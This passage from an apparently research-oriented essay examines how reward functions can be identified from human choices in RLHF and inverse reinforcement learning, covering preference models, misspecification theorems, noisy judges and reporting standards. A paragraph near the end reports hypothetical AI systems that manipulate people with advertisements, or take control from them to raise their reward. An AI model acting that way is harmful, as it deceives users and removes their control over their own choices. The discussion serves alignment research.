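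In the other case, each segment is a single step, as when chatbot developers treat each reply as one step. The partial-return formula then contains no later rewards, so the choices cannot show how much the person cares about the future.

Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose as the regret-based model assumes, unlimited choices identify which policies are best, even if nobody knows the discount. They use the fact that a segment has zero regret only if every decision in it is optimal. Under the model, people choose such a segment more than half the time over any segment with a mistake, so the segments chosen at least half the time against every other segment show which actions are best in each state.

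The theorem requires data on every possible pair of segments of a given length and a search over all reward functions and discounts. It also requires people to favour the segment with less regret, which they can do reliably only if they can recognise good decisions. This is a demanding requirement when the developer wants an AI system because people find the decisions hard. Even when these requirements are met, the theorem identifies only the best policies, which many different reward functions can share.

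### Why the wrong model often works

If people choose by regret, the success of systems trained under the partial-return model needs an explanation, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers one. Fitting that model to regret-based choices gives each action a score equal to its advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed, rather than its reward. In the robot's task, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2, though the true reward for both is −1.

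A policy trained to maximise these scores still heads for the goal. The best action in each state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so the best policy is the same as under the true reward. The scores also make learning easier, because each one already reflects an action's long-term consequences.

The old advantages become misleading if someone opens a shortcut behind the robot. A policy newly trained on the true reward of −1 per step would turn round and take it, but under the old advantages the robot still loses 2 points for turning round. The choices fit both readings of the scores equally well, but only a policy trained on the true reward adapts to the new environment.

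Estimation errors can also make a policy seek or avoid the end of a task. If the scores around a loop add up to more than zero, a policy can collect points for ever by repeating it. Knox and colleagues compared policies that maximised the total score with policies that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two kinds of policy performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which did better.

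The dispute hardly matters for a chatbot that answers one question and stops. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that, when chance plays no part, the two models agree about complete attempts that start and end in the same state. The models can disagree in longer conversations, where a person may prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question because it will lead to a better answer later. A high score for that reply could mean that the person values being asked questions, or that they expect the question to be useful.

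### Choices that depend on beliefs

The regret-based model assumes that people know what will happen after a segment ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure but wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A system that uses the grid's true rules, and assumes that the person knows them, will infer that the person likes the left edge.

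Their alternative scores a segment by its total reward plus $V(s_T)$, the value the person places on where it ends. The system estimates both the reward and $V$ from the choices, so $V$ can absorb the false belief about the left edge. Segments that end in the same place have the same $V$, so choices between them depend only on the reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward function recovered this way ranks whole futures as the person does, if the person has a reward function and chooses between segments by imagining how each would continue. Their proof assumes a particular form of error, so it does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about unknown planners. The extra function also makes the model more flexible, so a better fit would be less impressive.

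People may also misjudge the AI system itself. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) imagine a labeler who sees one car take a short road along a cliff and another take a longer, safer road. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. But if the labeler assumes perfect driving and the trained car makes small mistakes, the labeler's preference for the cliff road could send the car over the edge. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, and their choices changed too. Even a developer who knew that people choose by regret would therefore need to know whose future decisions those people had in mind.

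### Teaching people to fit the model

A developer could ask people to choose as the model assumes, instead of changing the model to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with versions of the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In the first experiment, about 40 people saw each segment's total reward, about 40 saw its regret, and about 40 saw neither. People who saw either number chose more as the model based on that number predicts, though nobody had told them to use it. A developer could not show people these numbers in practice, because calculating them requires the reward function that the developer is trying to learn.

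Training is more practical. The researchers taught ten people to calculate totals and ten to calculate regret, and both groups' choices moved towards the model they had learned. When other participants received the same training and then judged a different game with a spaceship, only the training on totals carried over. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate. Even so, in the new game, the regret-based model fitted untrained people's choices better than the partial-return model fitted the choices of people trained on totals, which supports the 2022 finding.

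The simplest intervention changed only the question, with nine people in each group:

| Question | Intended model | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | None | Used for comparison |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small but statistically significant shift |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Shift too small to distinguish from chance |

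The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random tunnels, the team asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each segment had ended up, including the effect of luck. The only statistically significant shift was towards the regret-based model, which ignores luck.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change only how people express their reward functions, not the functions themselves. That is plausible in the delivery game, where the instructions fixed the rewards. The researchers could also check the results against those rewards, and most of the interventions led to better policies. One exception was training people to compare totals, which made their choices fit the partial-return model better but led to worse policies. The team attributes this to that model's identification problems.

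Outside a game, changing the question may change what people are judging. The person with the business plan might say that they prefer the flattering review, but that the blunt one reflects better judgement. Both answers could be honest, and neither question reveals a single underlying value more clearly than the other. The developer who words the question chooses whether the reward model learns which review people prefer or which one they think reflects better judgement.

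If a developer trains labelers to compare totals, a close fit to the partial-return model is no evidence that people naturally choose that way. The fit is still useful, because inferring rewards from those labels requires only that the labelers followed the rule. Labelers' answers to different questions can also complement each other. For example, choices based on totals show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and those based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

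### A closed café and ninety-nine boring days

A researcher can also be wrong about what people know, what they can do, or how they plan. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting their passwords might appear to enjoy resetting them. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not assess a cheaper one. A robot that does not account for this will infer that the shopper values flashy packaging.

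Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who had nine days to finish a tedious task and put it off until the last. After six days, a model that treated her as rational apart from random errors assigned a very high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort of doing it. When she finally did it, the model attributed the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate of how much she cared returned roughly to where it had started. A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

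Steinhardt and Evans's most troubling example is someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will predict 99 per cent of their actions correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but with two small mistakes about how the plan works, it will score 98 per cent. A developer who selected by accuracy would then choose the model that is wrong about the person's values. Steinhardt and Evans accept that a model that includes the goal might better predict details, such as which boring tasks the person does first. But they warn that simple models have sometimes made better predictions than ones that seemed closer to the underlying mechanism. For many years, for example, models that predicted each word from the few before it outperformed models built on grammatical structure.

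### How accurate must the choice model be?

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the distortion can be very large. Their theorem concerns demonstrations in tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones.

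Suppose people pick a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ describes whether they like low or high numbers. Someone picks 0.9, which suggests a high $\theta$. But people with a $\theta$ near 0 might have a quirk that makes them a billion times as likely to pick numbers within an interval around 0.9 that is a trillionth wide. The quirk would affect fewer than one choice in a thousand, so the assumed model would be almost exactly right. Yet the quirk would make a choice of 0.9 far more likely to have come from someone who likes low numbers.

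Hong and colleagues consider such a precisely placed quirk unlikely, and give a condition that excludes it. The condition, strong log-concavity, roughly means that raising the reward for something never makes a person who already prefers it switch to something else. If it holds, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

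where $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true reward parameters, $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the assumed and actual behaviour, and $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. With $c = 1$ and an average divergence of 0.02, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves this limit, though the error itself need not fall with every improvement to the model.

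They also tested this on a game in which ten people tried to land a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers moved their model from perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour, their estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the researchers had only one number to infer, and they moved the model directly towards an imitation of the players, which a researcher correcting one bias at a time cannot do.

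Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that the favourable result assumes the data single out one reward function, which they seldom do. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two reward functions with parameters near zero can be close together yet rank all policies in opposite orders. Using a measure based on how reward functions rank policies, they prove that the standard models of behaviour guarantee little if the assumed discount or the assumed odds of each outcome are even slightly wrong, but that an error in the assumed amount of random noise does no harm.

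The cause is the same as with the robot's middle state, where a bonus for entering and a penalty for leaving cancel at only one discount. If the researcher assumes a discount of 0.91, a bonus of 910 and a penalty of 1,000 fit the owner's indifference to that state perfectly. But if the owner's discount is actually 0.9, the same bonus and penalty make each visit worth 10 points. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one.

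Neither side's theorems show how large the error usually is. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a person's irrationality harmed the inferred rewards much more when the system wrongly assumed the person was rational apart from noise than when it knew about the irrationality. This suggests that better models of people are worth having even without a guarantee. In a short talk, *Optimized Misalignment* (2023), Dragan reached a similar conclusion but conceded that the log-concavity condition is probably not quite true of people. The condition also cannot hold for the parameters of an ordinary neural network, because it implies that different parameter settings always give different choice probabilities, and in a network many settings give the same ones.

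## What data and assumptions would identify a reward function

Several reward functions can fit the same choices, even with a good choice model. How to narrow them down depends on why they fit equally well. The features they reward may always have occurred together, or nobody may have measured how noisy the choices were. It may also be unclear whether people chose something for immediate pleasure or as a step towards a later benefit, or whether a choice reflects a bias or a value.

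### Features that always occur together

If the correct answer in every pair is also the long one, a developer can separate the effects of correctness and length by writing answers that are correct and short. The same approach works for more features, but the number of kinds of comparison needed depends on how the developer assumes the features combine. Suppose that an answer either has or lacks each of ten features, such as correctness, length and politeness. If the reward is a weighted sum, ten kinds of comparison are enough, one for each feature, between answers that differ only in that feature. If the features can interact, so that politeness is pleasant in a correct answer and grating in a wrong one, there are 1,024 kinds of answer, and linking them all, directly or through other answers, takes at least 1,023 kinds of comparison. A developer who tests only ten kinds therefore assumes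 that the features add up. Neither design measures the effect of features that nobody listed.

In robotics, the missing comparisons often involve failures. *Position* argues that reward models for robots overrate poor work because developers train them mainly on successful attempts, in which progress and care go together. In one example, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on a table without touching a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three reward models in the study kept raising their scores during the collision.

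Artificial failures are only a partial substitute for real ones. One of the three models was trained on recordings of successes that its developers had altered, which do not show how a robot really fails. Another model used GPT-5 to score videos. When the researchers added recordings of real failures to its prompt, its scores matched people's judgments more often and it approved fewer serious failures. Such recordings help a model rank the kinds of failure they contain, but they do not show how to rank other kinds, including those too dangerous to stage.

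*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to separate the causes of people's preferences from features that merely accompany them, without collecting new comparisons. The method splits the network's representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A small extra network learns to predict people's choices from the other part, while training adjusts the representation to make those predictions fail. Unlike many earlier methods, this one doesn't require the developer to name the misleading feature, such as length. In tests on mathematics and dialogue, it produced more accurate reward models that were less sensitive to length and flattery.

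The method cannot identify which of two perfectly correlated features causes people's choices. If the chosen answer is always both correct and longer, length predicts the choices as well as correctness does. Training would then push both features out of the part meant to hold irrelevant ones. A further penalty makes the other part keep as little information as possible, so it might keep length and drop correctness. The method should work better when the correlation is imperfect, because correctness can then predict choices better than length does. A direct test would lengthen an answer without changing its content and ask people to choose between the two versions.

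### Small differences and noisy judges

A choice probability shows only how large a difference in reward is compared with the noise in people's judgements. Suppose that a judge's impression of each answer varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with average $r$ and spread $s$. The judge then chooses A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = F\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

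where $F$ is the cumulative standard normal curve. A precise judge might value A at 1 and B at 0 on average, with a spread of 0.5 for each. A noisy judge might value them at 4 and 0, with a spread of 2. Both choose A 92 per cent of the time, so no number of comparisons between A and B would show which judge cares more.

The method in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds labels that say whether an answer clears each of two fixed thresholds. Call an answer acceptable if the judge's impression of it is at least 0, and excellent if it is at least 1:

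| | Precise judge | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A over B | 92% | 92% |
| Calls A acceptable | 98% | 98% |
| Calls A excellent | 50% | 93% |

One threshold is not enough, because the average's distance from it and the spread could both double without changing the percentage. With two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, the developer converts each percentage into $z$, the number of spreads by which the average exceeds the threshold. Then

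$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

For the precise judge, $z_1$ is 2 and $z_2$ is 0, so the spread is 0.5 and the average is 1. For the noisy judge, $z_1$ is 2 and $z_2$ is 1.5, so the spread is 2 and the average is 4.

The threshold labels also remove the unknown constant for each prompt, so an operator could use the scores to block every answer below a fixed level. With unlimited data, the labels would identify both numbers without any comparisons. But this assumes that impressions follow a normal distribution and that the thresholds mean the same thing to every judge and for every prompt. If one judge is strict about what counts as excellent, the estimated rewards for the answers that judge labels will be too low.

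In the paper's experiments, the threshold labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. The method did better than competing methods on four datasets in which people often disagreed. But the unit of its scores came from another model's scale, so the experiments do not show that the method can measure how much people care.

Response times are another source of evidence, because people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, uses this pattern. Because some people read faster than others and some texts take longer to read, the method compares response times only within similar groups, such as choices by the same person. It assumes only that a faster choice within a group means a larger difference in reward, and it doesn't need a formula relating time to strength.

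Ranking the differences in this way reveals a good deal about their relative sizes. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and chooses between A and B faster than between B and C. The gap between A and B is then larger, so B's reward lies less than halfway from C's to A's. Comparisons with options whose rewards fall in between would narrow B's position further. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings identify the reward function except for its zero point and its unit.

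Response times might also have exposed the problem with the new answer that a minority hated, because those people would probably have rejected it much faster than the others accepted it.

In simulations of choices and response times, Kaufmann and colleagues' method matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with only 61 to 83 per cent of the data. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the information in those times. Their experiments with language models measured preference strength by how much annotators agreed with one another, so it is still uncertain how well the response times of real chatbot labelers would work. Asking labelers to state how strong their preference is avoids the problem of reading speed, but it takes more effort, and people may be poor judges of their own certainty.

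### Liking a place or passing through it

An agent's behaviour in one environment may not reveal everything it values. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square, x. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. A researcher can find out which by moving the walls. In one of the new mazes, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, so it must value y for its own sake.

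Amin and Singh also work out what a researcher could learn with complete control over where each action leads. The researcher first finds the agent's best and worst states by having it choose between pairs of states. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70 per cent chance of the best state, the current state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

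One experiment can test many states at once, so with 100 states it takes only about 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 7 to place all the others to within 0.01. If the agent plans perfectly, this identifies everything about the reward function except its unit and zero point. The gambles also measure the size of rewards without relying on the agent's mistakes.

Researchers rarely have that much control, but two environments can be enough. Suppose people choose with a known amount of randomness and their reward function stays the same. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing these people under two different discount factors, or two different sets of outcome probabilities, can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping.

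Suppose someone decides each day whether to stay where they are or move between home and the office. On a plain account of their values, every reward is 0. On a shaped account, which gives home a potential of 10 at a discount of 0.9, the rewards are:

| Action | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Stay at home | −1 |
| Leave home for the office | −10 |
| Stay at the office | 0 |
| Return home from the office | 9 |

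At a discount of 0.9, every plan that starts at home totals −10, whether the person stays for ever or leaves at once and never returns, so the shaped rewards predict the same choices as the plain ones. At a discount of 0.5, staying at home for ever totals −2 and leaving at once for good still totals −10. Someone with the shaped rewards would therefore stay at home, while someone with the plain ones would remain indifferent.

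A researcher cannot easily change how patient someone is, but can have them play a game that may end after any move. A 10 per cent chance of ending after each move has the same effect on later rewards as a discount factor of 0.9, and a 50 per cent chance has the same effect as a factor of 0.5.

Two environments fail to identify the reward function if one change to it counts as harmless shaping in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition of Cao and colleagues in this way. With potentials $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ for the two environments, the equation

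$$\gamma_1\,\mathbb{E}_1[\Phi_1(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi_1(s) = \gamma_2\,\mathbb{E}_2[\Phi_2(s') \mid s,a] - \Phi_2(s)$$

must hold for every state and action only when both potentials are constant. In the example, the −1 for staying at home would require a potential of 2 at a discount of 0.5. But that potential would change the reward for leaving by −2, and the shaped account changes it by −10. The change is therefore not shaping at the new discount.

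Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this condition to a count of independent equations. The unknowns are the long-run values of each state in each environment, four in the example. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function is identified up to a constant if and only if the choices provide one fewer independent equation than there are unknowns. In the example they provide three, and what remains unknown is a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. If only the discount changes, the choices provide enough equations when the actions differ enough in where they lead.

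A deadline can replace the second environment. On the last day there is no future to consider, so a person who has the shaped rewards and is at home would compare −1 for staying with −10 for leaving. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour up to a known deadline can identify the reward function if the actions are varied enough and every state can be reached. They assume that rewards do not change as the deadline approaches and that the researcher knows what each final state is worth.

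The anchor method Kang describes would also give the true rewards if the researcher knew one reward in each state from another source, such as company accounts showing what a new engine costs.

The results for two environments assume that an action's reward stays the same when its outcomes become more or less likely, which is false for the driver who hates traffic jams. Changing only the discount avoids this problem, but the environments still have to differ enough for the difference to show in the data. If the new discount in the example were 0.91 instead of 0.5, staying at home and leaving for good would differ by 1.1 points instead of 8, and small errors in the estimated choice probabilities could hide that gap. Cao and colleagues give a similar warning, and Rolland and colleagues add that small errors in the estimated outcome probabilities can make the count unreliable.

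Observing choices in more environments cannot remove every ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward function cannot be identified if the situation includes something that changes regardless of what the person does, such as the weather. Adding 5 points to a commuter's reward function for every sunny day, whatever they do, would not change their choices. This does not matter for a system that only plans around the weather, but it would matter for one that could change the weather, because the commuter's choices do not show what they would give up for sunshine. Rolland and colleagues also find conditions under which a reward function that fits several experts leads to the best policy in a new environment, even though the data do not identify the reward function.

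### Values and errors

Watching people in more environments does not remove the ambiguity established by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because an imperfect planner may make different mistakes in each one. The same limit applies to comparisons, however well designed. Suppose a developer lengthens some answers without adding content, and people choose the longer version 73 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that length makes people more likely to choose an answer, but it does not show whether they value length or are biased towards it. Yang and colleagues make the normative assumption that length is irrelevant to the reward. This is probably right for padding and wrong for someone who wants a thorough explanation.

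Evidence of another kind can separate the two explanations if the developer assumes something about what it means. One option is to point out that the two versions make the same claims, then ask people whether they want to change their choice. The developer might assume that someone who was merely swayed by length would change it 80 per cent of the time, and someone who values length 20 per cent of the time. If a judge changes three choices out of four, the odds in favour of bias rise by a factor of

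$$\frac{0.8^3 \times 0.2}{0.2^3 \times 0.8} = 16.$$

Four answers to this question therefore provide evidence that ten million comparisons could not. But the factor of 16 depends entirely on the assumed 80 and 20 per cent. Someone who thinks people change their choices mainly to please the researcher might put both figures at 80 per cent, and the same answers would then provide no evidence.

People's self-corrections are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently when the question order changed, and other research on people's failure to notice their own biases. A developer can at least vary the order and wording of the questions, and give less weight to corrections that appear under only one version.

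Other people may catch errors that a person does not notice in their own choices. Several reviewers could judge whether the same choice was a mistake. If they agree, the developer has evidence that they share a normative assumption, though that assumption can also be a prejudice. For instance, the reviewers may all regard a taste for long answers as a weakness because none of them needs much explanation.

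Researchers can also study errors where they already know the goal, as in the delivery-van game. A developer could fit a model of those errors and apply it to choices about chatbot answers. This assumes that people make similar errors in both settings, which the developer cannot check for chatbot answers because the goal there is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one early method as promising. It starts with a planner that is rational apart from noise, then adapts it to fit systematic mistakes.

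Developers need a further assumption about choices that the AI system itself has influenced. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. Such a system may score well by making people want something that is easy to supply. Even a system given people's true reward function could often increase the reward by taking control from people who pursue their own goals badly. To prevent this, developers would have to specify how much people's control over their own choices matters, which Armstrong and Mindermann's formal model does not do.

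### A standard for reporting

A developer could apply Roberts and Pashler's three steps to a reward model by naming its rivals, stating in advance which results would rule out each one, collecting the comparisons needed to test them, and publishing the rivals that remain.

A developer can produce some of the rivals by repeating the training with different seeds and base models. Others should represent specific worries, for example by rewarding only length. To choose which comparisons to collect, the developer could adapt Amin and Singh's rule for choosing mazes. At each step, Amin and Singh pick the maze that would exclude the most remaining reward functions even if the agent behaved in the least informative way. They prove that this rule needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

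They tested it on grids of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points on average. They recovered the rewards effectively when they chose a series of mazes by their rule. To use the rule, a developer must decide how much weight to give each candidate, and should publish that decision too, since it determines what counts as a large reduction.

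The example of correct and long answers shows why the developer should publish the set of remaining functions as well as the best candidate. Suppose the reward is $w_a a + w_l l$, with weights that add up to 2, and people chose the correct short answer in nine of the ten extra comparisons. If the developer keeps every function under which these choices are at least a twentieth as probable as under the best one, the remaining functions range from about $1.1a + 0.9l$ to $4.1a - 2.1l$. This excludes the function that values only length, but the remaining functions disagree about whether a correct answer should be long or short.

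With 1,000 comparisons, of which 880 favour the correct answer, the same rule leaves a weight on correctness between about 1.9 and 2.1 and a weight on length between about −0.12 and 0.12. The developer could then report:

| Rival | What would exclude it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Values only length | People choose correct short answers over wrong long ones | Excluded |
| Adds 10 points to correct short answers and wrong long ones | People choose correct long answers over wrong long ones | Open until someone collects these comparisons |
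| Has rewards and noise twice as large | Judgements against two fixed thresholds | Open until someone collects these labels |
| Values brevity, with an equal bias towards length | No choices, but corrections might if they reveal values | Depends on the stated assumption |
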